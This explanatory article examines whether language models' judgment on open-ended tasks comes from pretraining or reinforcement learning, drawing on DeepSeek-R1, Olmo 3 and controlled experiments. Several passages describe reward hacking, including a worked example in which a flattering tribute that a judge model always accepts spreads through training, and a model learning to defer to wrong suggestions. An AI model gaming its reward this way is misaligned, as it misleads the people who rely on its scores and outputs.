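# Pretraining scale and reinforcement learning as sources of judgment in language models

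## The hypothesis and the stages of training it concerns

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text one small piece at a time. People use these models for equations and code, and also for drafting speeches, talking over family quarrels and interpreting poems. Developers train a model in stages, and researchers disagree about which stage gives it whatever skill it has with speeches, quarrels and poems.

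One common view is that language models get their judgment mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, where the model learns to imitate a very large amount of human text. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from a later stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. On this view, that later stage improves little else, so models' writing and advice would stop improving when pretraining did, even if they kept getting better at mathematics.

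### How developers make a chatbot

Pretraining is usually the longest stage of training. The developer gathers web pages, books, code and academic papers and cuts them into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the actual next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states this objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the text. Researchers track progress with log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss is better. For example, a token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given nine tenths has a loss of 0.11.

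Pretraining text contains eulogies, advice columns and hostile book reviews, and a model predicts them better if it captures what separates a practised writer from a clumsy one, even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward good writing or sound advice. The hypothesis is that a model's judgment originates in this learning. Developers call the result of pretraining a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it is unreliable in conversation. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

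Post-training is everything after pretraining. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses token by token, as in pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 such examples for the model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). About 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and answering factual questions.

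In reinforcement learning, the model writes several of its own responses, a scorer rates each one, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer can be a checker (a program or an answer key) or a reward model, a separate network that learned from human preferences to score whole responses. Researchers call training with a checker reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and training with a reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

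The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of building an open model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining took about 47 days, on 5.5 trillion tokens, and all of post-training took about 9 days. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with learning from raw data as the cake, learning from labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, Nathan Lambert argues that reinforcement learning is now a larger part of training than the cherry suggests. His example is a later version of the same Olmo model, which had a further run of nearly four weeks on 220 chips, using roughly a seventh as much chip time as its pretraining.

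### One prompt for each kind of reward

DeepSeek's paper includes a competition problem that asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The correct answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The obvious approach, squaring both sides twice, produces an equation with four real solutions, only one of which solves the original equation. A response that adds up all four gets zero. In training, the model has to put its final answer in a box so that a program can find it and compare it with the key. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, however clear or elegant the working is.

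DeepSeek had its model write 16 responses to each question. The algorithm measures how far each response's reward is above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the parameters shift to make the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and provide no signal for training. After enough of this training, models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and people call them reasoning models. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first successful ones.

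No program can grade the reply to a request for advice like this one: "My brother and I haven't spoken since our father's funeral. He says I left him to arrange everything, and he's partly right. How do I start?" One response might suggest a two-line message that admits the brother's point about the funeral and asks for nothing back. Another might give a five-step plan for difficult conversations. To train a reward model, developers collect many such pairs, record which response people prefer, and fit a network to score the preferred one higher. During reinforcement learning, the reward model takes the request and the whole response as input and returns a score.

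*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) writes the checker's reward as 1[ans(y) ≡ a(x)], which equals 1 when the final answer in response y matches the reference answer a(x) to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The reward model's score is written r(x, y), whereas the checker's reward also requires the reference answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people can be involved in the scoring only indirectly. To train the reward model that rated helpfulness for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had another of its language models, called a judge model in this role, compare pairs of responses. The judge model compared each pair four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The last round of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 combined both kinds of reward, using checkers for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests,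 including creative writing.

### Open-ended tasks and judgment

The request about the brother is an open-ended task, meaning one with no answer key. Some researchers call this a "fuzzy task". *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the AI researcher Jan Leike's spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A grader can verify success on the crispest tasks, such as mathematical proofs, and experts agree on the answer. At the fuzzy end, the criteria are hard to state and reasonable experts may disagree.

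Writing is the standard example, and *Writing-Zero* (2025) places it at the far end of a similar spectrum, with mathematics and code at the other. Other examples are giving advice and interpreting a poem or the implications of a research paper's results. These tasks tend to have many acceptable responses, each of which meets only some of the task's needs, a difficulty that *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes for open-ended work in general. A letter to the brother can be warm but useless, or practical but cold, and there is no agreed way to weigh warmth against usefulness.

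A task can be graded even if it has no answer key. Hardly anyone could write down a rule for whether a photograph shows a bus, but anyone can tell, and Bowkis and colleagues count this as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise. They call a task hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically wrong. Giving advice on a quarrel may well be hard to supervise, since people tend to like advice that takes their side.

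Judgment here means the ability to tell better responses to an open-ended task from worse ones, and to produce the better ones. These two abilities don't always go together. Many people can recognize a good eulogy but could not write one, and a model might likewise rank essays well but write them badly.

### McLaughlin's essay

Aidan McLaughlin stated the hypothesis early and bluntly in *The Problem with Reasoners*, a November 2024 essay. Earlier that year, he had argued that developers could get models to think for longer instead of building bigger ones, and he took OpenAI's o1, released in preview two months before the essay, as proof. In the essay, he gives his reasons for thinking that longer thinking was not enough.

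The argument starts with an older reinforcement learning system, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself. It could surpass human players because every game ends in a definite result and it could play as many games as it needed. McLaughlin had once wondered how to train a program in the same way to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grades could serve as the reward, but then the program would never surpass the teacher. Breakthroughs in philosophy could serve instead, but they are too rare to learn from. McLaughlin concludes that reinforcement learning needs clear and frequent reward, which most domains lack.

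Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how the company had trained o1. McLaughlin guessed that it had used a large set of questions with known answers and rewarded the model for getting them right. If so, o1 would improve at other tasks only if its skill on those questions carried over. McLaughlin thought it did not, based on a few benchmark scores and a comparison of two haiku. McLaughlin therefore saw larger models as the way forward, but the industry seemed to have given up on making them. If developers built only better reasoning models, AI would stay "stuck at GPT-4-level" in corporate strategy, philosophy papers, social trends and feedback on essays.

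The premise about reward has held up. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei turned it into a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. One of Wei's conditions is that everyone agrees on what a good solution looks like, which most disputes do not meet. The step to larger models had much weaker support. McLaughlin found o1-preview very good on unfamiliar tasks and attributed this to its size, but the essay's only evidence of that size is that the model cost about as much as the original GPT-4 and behaved like it.

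The essay's picture of the industry is out of date. McLaughlin was unsure that a GPT-4.5 would ever appear, but OpenAI released one in February 2025. Pretraining gains looked weak from 2024 to late 2025, then sped up sharply in 2026. The essay's prediction applied only if larger models didn't arrive, so their arrival doesn't refute it, but the reasoning behind the prediction now needs to be tested separately.

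### Three claims in one

The hypothesis packs together three claims:

1. The source claim: judgment comes mainly from pretraining at scale.
2. The transfer claim: reinforcement learning on checkable rewards does not carry over to open-ended tasks.
3. The stall claim: open-ended skills stop improving when pretraining gains slow.

Either the transfer claim or the source claim could be true without the other. Even if the transfer claim is true, and practising only mathematics doesn't improve a model's advice, the source claim could be false, because good examples or a reward model might do more for that advice than pretraining does. The source claim could be true and the transfer claim false if most of a model's judgment came from pretraining but practice with a checker added a small, real gain.

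The source claim, which is about where a skill came from, is easy to confuse with the stall claim, which is about what happens to the skill next. For example, readers might rate a model's essays at 50 out of 100, with pretraining accounting for 40 of those points. If pretraining then stops improving but better post-training adds 4 points a year, the source claim stays true for years, while the stall claim is false from the start. The stall claim follows from the source claim only if post-training has little left to add. The stall claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to the source of judgment, for instance if developers had put all their effort into mathematics and code.

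The source claim would be weakened if, for example, two models that share a base model and differ only in post-training gave advice that readers rated further apart than the advice of a small and a large model with identical post-training. A defender could reply that post-training only draws out what the model had already learned in pretraining. If so, a smaller base model given the same post-training should stop improving at a lower level, however long the training continues.

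The transfer claim would be weaker if a base model trained only on mathematics, with only a checker to grade it, and readers who did not know which model was which then preferred its essays to those of a suitable control. The control must be a copy of the base model trained only to answer in an orderly format, because base models answer so erratically that almost any training makes them look better. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, was weak at writing and open-domain questions, and DeepSeek blamed its narrow training. But the model had also skipped supervised fine-tuning, so its weakness can't be attributed entirely to the checker.

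The transfer claim could also be true for a reason that has little to do with reward. Leike, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the company had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess was that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels. If so, a longer chain of thought would not improve performance on them, however well the model had learned to produce one.

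The stall claim is the easiest to test with existing evidence. It is false if readers prefer newer models' essays and advice to older models' over a period when log-perplexity barely improved. The months from 2024 to late 2025 are close to a natural experiment.

### The rival view

The main rival view is compatible with the whole transfer claim. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the reward measures, so a reward for correct sums may well teach nothing about condolence letters, but the letters should improve if the reward reflected their quality. *Writing-Zero* reports stable training of this sort for creative writing, with a reward model that compares pairs of texts against written principles. The research group Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that the method might extend to any work whose quality is easy to recognise, such as a paper by the philosopher Paul Grice whose argument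 readers widely regard as strong, though nobody can formally verify it. The group thought fields such as legal writing and financial modelling might gain.

McLaughlin's example of the teacher is the obvious objection, but it is weaker than it looks because comparing two essays is usually easier than writing either. A teacher can often tell which essay is better without being able to write one as good, so a student who keeps whatever the teacher prefers may end up writing better than the teacher. The student stops improving when the teacher can no longer tell the difference, or when the student learns to please the teacher with writing that isn't good.

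DeepSeek ran into that last problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 training steps in its last round, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the score. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to concentrate a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. So the rival view needs a reward that still agrees with good readers after the model has trained against it for a long time.

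## Arguments from what each training signal can teach

Pretraining and reinforcement learning adjust the same parameters using very different information. Part of the dispute over the source and transfer claims depends on that difference, and a little mathematics shows much of what each stage could and could not teach.

### The two objectives

In pretraining, the loss on a text of T tokens is

L = −Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

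where π is the probability the model assigns and the sum runs over all T positions. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the score of the actual next token in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose a letter to a widow contains the words "I keep thinking about his laugh", and the model had given "laugh" a probability of 0.1 and "smile" 0.3. The step pushes "laugh" up by 0.9 units and "smile" down by 0.3. The next word brings its own correction, and so does the one after that.

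In reinforcement learning with a checker, the objective is the average of the checker's reward R, which is 1 or 0. The policy gradient, the direction in which the algorithm moves the parameters, is the average over the model's own responses of

(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁).

Here x is the prompt, a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, and b is a baseline such as the average reward of the group. The sum has the same form as in pretraining, but a single number multiplies every term. In the earlier example of 16 responses with 4 right, every token of a right response gets the weight +1.73, including any mistake the model later corrected. Every token of a wrong response gets −0.58, including the nine good steps before the error. Only averaging over many responses can reveal which tokens mattered.

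*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts at most one bit of information for each response that a checker marks right or wrong. A run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses to each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million responses that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero supply at most 5.3 million. Supervised training supplies roughly one bit per token, and Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about a million times the number of those responses. The company also froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained only a small add-on of about 3 million numbers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics worked as well this way as when it trained the whole model, as one would expect if there is little to store.

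A checker often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which pretraining never does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes this to the checker's single bit being about success at the task, while nearly all the information in pretraining concerns incidental matters, such as whether a writer chose "laugh" or "smile". It also notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses, with a correction at every token, does worse than reinforcement learning.

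The same essay still supports the transfer claim, because it argues that a few well-aimed bits can move a model only a short way and only in the rewarded direction. It adds that pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only appears to because predicting web text means practising an enormous number of tasks at once. If so, a model writes passable condolence letters because it practised on condolence letters, rather than through a general skill that practising algebra might also improve.

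### Qualities that the checker does not measure

Whether a checker for algebra could improve anything besides algebra depends on what tends to come along with right answers. An idealised version of reinforcement learning makes this exact. Take all the responses a model might give, each with a probability, and let training multiply each probability by a weight w. Responses with higher rewards get larger weights, and the weights average 1 so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Let s be some quality that the checker ignores, for instance 1 if a response is well judged and 0 if it isn't. The average of s was E[s] before the update and is E[w·s] after it. Since E[w] = 1, the change is

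E[w·s] − E[w]·E[s] = Cov(w, s),

the covariance of the weight with the quality. For a gentle update, with w = 1 + η(R − E[R]) and η a small step size, the change equals η·Cov(R, s). For an update that discards every wrong answer, it equals Cov(R, s)/E[R]. Either way, the quality moves in proportion to its covariance with the reward.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 50% are well judged, and 30% are both. The covariance between correctness and good judgment is then 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0, and if training keeps only the correct answers, the well-judged share stays at 50% (30 out of 60). If 40% are both, the covariance is 0.10 and the share rises to 67% (40 out of 60). If only 20% are both, the covariance is −0.10 and the share falls to 33%. With these totals, the overlap can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so training with the same checker and the same initial accuracy could result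 in a well-judged share anywhere from 17% to 83%.

Repeating the selection leaves the share at 67%, because once every remaining answer is correct, all the rewards are equal and the covariance is zero. In practice, developers keep adding harder problems, on which some answers are wrong, so the process can restart. Even then, a model gets no extra reward for the better judged of two correct answers.

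Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the general form of this result and identified it as the Price equation, which the evolutionary biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. They also showed that the effect can make judgment worse. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included a suggestion from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and the checker graded every answer correctly. The model still ended up following almost every wrong suggestion on a fixed set of 512 test questions when the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, but not when they were right 10% or 25% of the time. At 25%, a suggestion is no more accurate than a random guess, so it gives no information about the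 answer. The covariance estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means total deference.

In another experiment, on school mathematics problems, they tracked features inside a model that were associated with correct answers at the start of training. Most of these features rose for three to five steps and then levelled off, while accuracy kept improving. This is roughly the one-off gain that the idealised case predicts, though the run lasted only 20 steps.

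None of this yet covers a letter to a widow, because no checker grades one and so there is no reward for the letter's qualities to covary with. Training changes the probabilities of different letters only because the same parameters produce the letters and the algebra. The equation still holds on these prompts if w is the factor by which each letter's probability changed, but someone has to measure that factor. Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as a way of accounting for changes rather than forecasting them.

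Reinforcement learning could plausibly help or harm a model's open-ended answers. A model might pick up a habit of rereading the question before answering, which would help it write a letter, but it might just as easily pick up a clipped, symbol-heavy way of writing. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more varied reinforcement learning favours patterns of reasoning that work on every kind of problem over tricks that work on only one. The general pattern in this case is reasoning about what will earn reward, so even if it transfers, the model might well write the letter that it expects a grader to like. Only experiments on open-ended answers can settle which of these changes has the larger effect.

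### Pretraining as a mixture of writers

The source claim has its own theory. Web text has a vast number of authors, and one can think of a base model as a weighted mixture of them:

P(text | context) = Σₖ P(writer k | context) · P(text | writer k, context).

Scale helps a model imitate skilled writers. A small model may have to blend a rare and gifted essayist with similar but more common writers, so its imitation reads like an ordinary essay with longer words. A bigger model trained on more text can represent the essayist separately and needs fewer clues to infer that she wrote the opening paragraph. Both improvements lower the loss, and it is hard to see where else a model would get such detailed knowledge of good prose.

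But the loss also trains the model to match how common each kind of writer is. Suppose that 5% of the condolence letters on the web are excellent. A model that gives excellent letters a probability of 5% has an average loss of 0.20 when predicting which kind comes next, whereas one that gives them 50% has a loss of 0.69. So a perfectly trained base model, asked for a condolence letter with no further clues, writes an excellent one about one time in twenty. Making the model larger improves the excellent letters but doesn't make them more frequent.

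In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a much simpler task. The input is a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Some training examples show the running product at every step, and the rest give only the answer, which is extremely hard to learn to predict directly. With 50 numbers and the steps shown in a quarter of the examples, a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned to write out the steps a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed. When it always chose its most probable token, it did no better than chance, even after about 10 million examples. After the researchers switched to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately.

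The covariance result explains the jump. Responses that include the steps are always right and guesses are right half the time, so if a fraction p of responses include the steps, p + (1 − p)/2 of all responses are right. Among the right responses, the share with steps is 2p/(1 + p), so each round doubles the odds that a response includes them. A share of 5% becomes 9.5% after one round, then 17%, 30% and 46%.

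If gifted writers take the place of the worked examples, the formula shows that a reward increases their share only if it accepts their work more often than other people's. An algebra checker does accept careful writers' work more often on algebra problems. But if a checker accepted any condolence letter that got the name of the deceased right, gifted and clumsy writers would pass equally often, and the gifted writers' share would stay at 5% however long training continued.

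Reinforcement learning also needs good outputs to select from. In the same experiments, it sometimes failed when it began too early, because the model had not yet learned the step-by-step examples properly. This is probably the best theoretical support for the source claim, although the task is very different from literature. The evidence from real language models is a little less clear. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched a copy that had seen worked solutions to all the problems, then surpassed it, with solutions that looked different from those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that the later gains drew on pretraining, which is reasonable but hard to check.

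The mixture account also changes what the bit count means. Picking out one kind of writer from a thousand takes only about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A shortage of bits is therefore a serious obstacle to teaching a model to write from nothing, but it hardly limits training a model to write like the best of the writers it can already imitate. So someone who believes the source claim should expect post-training to improve a model's prose a great deal with fairly little training signal, but only up to the level of the best writers the base model has captured.

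### Whether imitation stops at the human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. He was disputing the common claim that a system trained on human text can't become much better than the humans who wrote it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, a model has to predict the results section of a scientific paper, while the scientists who wrote it only recorded what happened and may have had no idea beforehand. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing case notes on a disease that nobody understands. The doctors only have to record that a bat farmer came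 in with a cough and later had a fever, but a model that predicts the fever needs some sort of theory of the disease.

This refutes the strict version of the ceiling, since the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but it doesn't show that a real model gets there. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a reply to Yudkowsky. A model has limited capacity and will use it where prediction is easiest. If a person makes systematic mistakes, the easiest way to predict them may be to reproduce the thinking behind them, while predicting the person's random mistakes would take too much capacity for too little gain. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, asked whether a model might become clever in order to predict what people write, or might become clever because predicting what they write teaches it to copy useful steps of human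 thinking. Christiano expected the copying to matter a great deal until models get far beyond the human level. To the extent that Christiano is right, human thinking limits base models more than the mathematics implies.

Another reply proposed the test case of a model trained only on human chess games, which would presumably learn to play like a human and lose to a dedicated engine. Tom Shlomi answered that the order of the text matters. If each game's record states the winner before the moves, prompting a good enough predictor with "White wins" can produce better moves than those of the players in the data.

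Shlomi's trick can be tried on judgment. Suppose someone posts on a forum about a quarrel with a brother, a dozen strangers offer advice, and a month later the poster returns to say how it went. To predict the update, a model has to assess the advice, and its assessment isn't limited by the strangers' wisdom. But when asked for advice itself, the base model writes what a stranger would probably write. So pretraining could make a model better at assessing advice than at giving it. The trick would help only where the text records an outcome. For a eulogy, the nearest thing to an outcome is that people said it was moving, so the model would be limited by human taste, though not necessarily by the skill of any one human writer.

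### A learned reward in place of a checker

If a model is better at assessing advice than at giving it, developers can turn its assessments into a reward, as DeepSeek did to a small extent for DeepSeek-R1. This is the most direct argument against the idea that open-ended skills require larger models.

The case for training a model on its own judgments rests on evaluation being easier than generation. Someone who has read a lot of fiction but never written any would probably write better after a year of practice, even without showing the work to anyone. Sceptics have an equally good example. Nobody masters a martial art by imagining fights, because an imagined opponent does what the person imagining it expects.

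The difference seems to be where the evidence is. Everything needed to judge a short story is on the page, but much of what matters in judging advice happens elsewhere. Whether a two-line message to a brother ends a quarrel depends on the brother, and a judge model given only the message can assess at most whether it resembles messages that work. On this reasoning, learned rewards should do more for prose style than for advice or business strategy, which is not how people on either side usually divide the tasks.

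The more common objection is reward hacking, since a response may score well only because the judge overrates it. If true quality and the judge's error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, a response that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better than average. Under these conditions, selecting for higher scores still improves responses on average, but only by half as much as the scores rise.

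The trouble comes from rare, large errors. Suppose that one letter in 10,000 uses a trick, such as a lavish tribute to the reader's courage, that the judge model always accepts, while it accepts other letters half the time. The odds of the trick double with each round, as the odds of the worked examples did. After ten rounds it appears in 9% of letters, and after fourteen in 62%. A developer who read a hundred letters at the start would almost certainly have missed it. If the judge accepts excellent letters more than half the time, they also become more common for a while, so the early rounds look like progress. Eventually the trick overtakes everything that the judge accepts less reliably. The sceptics therefore expect learned rewards to produce a fixed improvement, not the continued gains seen in mathematics and code.

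Developers can reduce the problem by retraining the judge on the model's latest responses, so that its training covers the trick before the trick becomes widespread, or by letting the judge reason at length before it scores. Neither method eliminates the problem. The argument is about how much the model really improves before the learned reward fails, which has to be measured.

### Pretraining as the obstacle

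Some researchers accept that models lag in taste but don't attribute this to the lack of a checker. They point out that people acquire literary taste and scientific judgment from feedback that is noisy, late and partial. But people, unlike base models, have agency, meaning control over what they try before the feedback arrives. A child who chooses and designs her own science project and sees it fail learns something about which questions are worth asking, which she wouldn't learn by carrying out someone else's project.

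On this account, training shapes the parts of a network that helped produce the outcome. During pretraining, the model makes no choices, and its predictions don't affect the text that follows. Its choices affect what it sees next only in post-training, and by then most of its capacity has gone to predicting other people. Fine-tuning can sharpen what the model has already learned but can't easily add a new point of view. The standard illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a chamber while a gondola carried the other through the same sights. The carried kitten later failed to put out its paws when lowered towards a surface and did not avoid visible drops.

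The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the passenger got no feedback on its movements, whereas a base model gets a correction at every token. People also learn a good deal of taste from reading, which is about as passive as pretraining. The argument is stronger for research taste and other choices whose results come late, since finished texts rarely record the choices their authors rejected. It is less convincing for a condolence letter, which a person can learn to write well largely by reading good ones.

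If the argument is right, the source claim would be wrong about how to get better judgment, since more pretraining means more prediction without choice. Adding a reward model afterwards wouldn't fix the problem either. The proposed remedy is to give models control over their own learning much earlier, but it has no worked-out method.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about pretraining in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, though their argument is mostly about reasoning. A model that sees "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" can reduce its loss by learning that an equals sign follows the second number, without learning to add. They also note that most text gives conclusions without the steps that led to them. They conjecture that next-token prediction leaves models in a local minimum, a state that is better than anything nearby but not the best available,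 from which later reinforcement learning can't easily escape. Their point about missing steps could also apply to prose, since the web has the finished eulogy but not the drafts its author threw away.

Their evidence comes from Go on a small 9×9 board. One program learned from the games of the top 100 players and then improved by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from what it had first learned. The other learned by reinforcement learning alone. The second program won every game against a version trained only by imitation. Against the first program, it won 66% of games when the penalty was mild and 92% when it was strict. With no penalty and unlimited training, Han and colleagues expect the two programs to end up equally good.

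Developers put the same kind of penalty on language models because, without it, a model can drift into gibberish that still scores well. In Go, the rules decide who won, so there is nothing to exploit and a looser penalty gives better play. When a model writes a condolence letter, the penalty stops it from finding the judge's blind spots, but also from finding a way of writing that is better than anything it has read.

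Developers also can't leave out the human text. *The Problem with Reasoners* argues that an agent can't learn from rewards on language tasks until it understands language. Han and colleagues agree that starting from nothing is infeasible with a vocabulary of some 40,000 tokens, and propose beginning with artificial tasks that have definite answers and use a much smaller vocabulary. A model trained on those tasks might reason better than one trained on web pages, but it would still need another source to learn what people find consoling.

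## Experiments on whether checkable rewards improve open-ended answers

Comparing a model trained with a checker to one trained with a reward model is a flawed test of whether practising algebra improves a model's advice. The two models usually differ in both the prompts they practised on and the kind of score they learned from, so either difference could explain why one gives better advice.

### One base model, different prompts and rewards

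Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, and trained copies with the same algorithm and settings. Each copy went through 5,000 prompts 15 times, which took about three hours on eight GPUs.

The prompts came from three pools. The mathematics pool held competition problems. The general pool held questions with known answers, mostly from science and engineering, such as how much work friction does when someone drags a 150 kg mass for 10 metres. The chat pool held ordinary chatbot requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A checker could score answers to the mathematics and general prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model could score answers to prompts from any pool.

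Yin and colleagues tested the copies on two chat benchmarks, in which a judge model grades answers to user requests. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests. The judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won, with decisive wins and losses counting triple. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, compares answers with those of the later GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. They also used MATH500, which measures the percentage of 500 competition math problems that a model solves.

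| Prompts | Reward | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 26.5 | 4.3 | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 64.2 | 29.9 | 79.8 |
| General | Checker | 65.9 | 35.1 | 77.6 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 65.8 | 34.3 | 78.8 |
| General | Reward model | 73.7 | 47.8 | 78.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.4 | 61.2 | 79.2 |

Training only on competition mathematics made the model much better at chat. The checker on mathematics raised its Arena-Hard score by 37.7 points, about 71% of the 52.9-point gain from the reward model on chat prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the checker produced about 45% of the reward model's gain. The transfer claim, taken literally, would not predict these gains.

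But the checker's gains ran out quickly. On AlpacaEval 2, the copy that practised mathematics with a checker had reached 27.2 after five passes through its prompts, and ten more passes only took it to 29.9. The copy that practised chat went from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same ten passes. More questions didn't help the checker either. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a checker on 230,000 general questions, 46 times as many prompts, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard and 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. That comparison is looser than the others, since the other team used its own recipe. With the reward model, by contrast, 1,000 chat prompts were enough to reach 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and 3,000 reached 46.4. (The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the gain isn't purely from the extra prompts.)

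The middle rows of the table help to explain the gap. With mathematics prompts, replacing the checker with the reward model added only 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Keeping the reward model and moving from mathematics to chat prompts added another 13.6 and 26.9 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from the training prompts. Answers to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are right, so a reward model has little else to reward. On the general questions, where explanations can vary more in quality, replacing the checker with the reward model added 7.8 and 12.7 points.

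Training on mathematics transferred to chat about as poorly with a reward model as with a checker, so the checker only partly explains the poor transfer. Its main limitation is that it can't score answers to chat prompts at all, which is why the table has no row for a checker with chat prompts.

Practising chat helped with mathematics much more than practising mathematics helped with chat. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics, yet the copy that practised chat solved 79.2% of the MATH500 problems, against 79.8% for the copy that practised mathematics with a checker. Better formatting doesn't fully explain this, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 20.0%. These short runs probably mostly draw out skills that the base model already has. On AIME, a much harder mathematics exam, practice with the checker nearly doubled the model's accuracy on a single attempt,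 from 7.7% to 14.3%, but the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts only rose from 33.3% to 38.9%. The base model could already solve many of these problems occasionally, and training made it do so more often.

### Learning to answer at all

A base model can do badly at chat for reasons unrelated to judgment. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's answers ran on to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics practice with a checker. If all the base model's overlong answers lost their comparisons, its other answers must have averaged about 36. Raising the overlong answers to that average would explain about 9 of the 38 points gained from the practice. Failures unrelated to judgment probably explain more than that, since a base model can also repeat itself or restate the question without answering it.

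A better test starts from a model that post-training has already taught to answer prompts. Yin and colleagues ran the same recipe on one such model, Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training with the checker on mathematics raised its score from 26.0 to 27.2 on Arena-Hard and from 20.8 to 23.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Training with the reward model on chat prompts raised the same starting scores to 45.9 and 35.1. The checker's gain was therefore 6% of the reward model's on Arena-Hard and 17% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 71% and 45% when training began from a base model.

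One objection is that the Llama model didn't learn much mathematics either. Its MATH500 score rose only from 43.6 to 46.8, so it had little improvement to transfer to open-ended answers. *DeepSeek-R1* largely answers this objection by reporting scores for each training stage of a 671-billion-parameter model. After supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples, the model scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard and 50.1 on AlpacaEval 2. A round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning then raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 59.0% to 74.0%, while Arena-Hard fell to 73.2 and AlpacaEval 2 rose to 55.8. The large gain in mathematics came with almost no overall change in chat.

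The model's last round of training, which combined checkers with reward models, had the opposite effect. Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 and AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6, while the AIME score rose by less than two points. The two large gains can't be attributed entirely to the reward models, but the results of the earlier round make it unlikely that the checkers contributed much.

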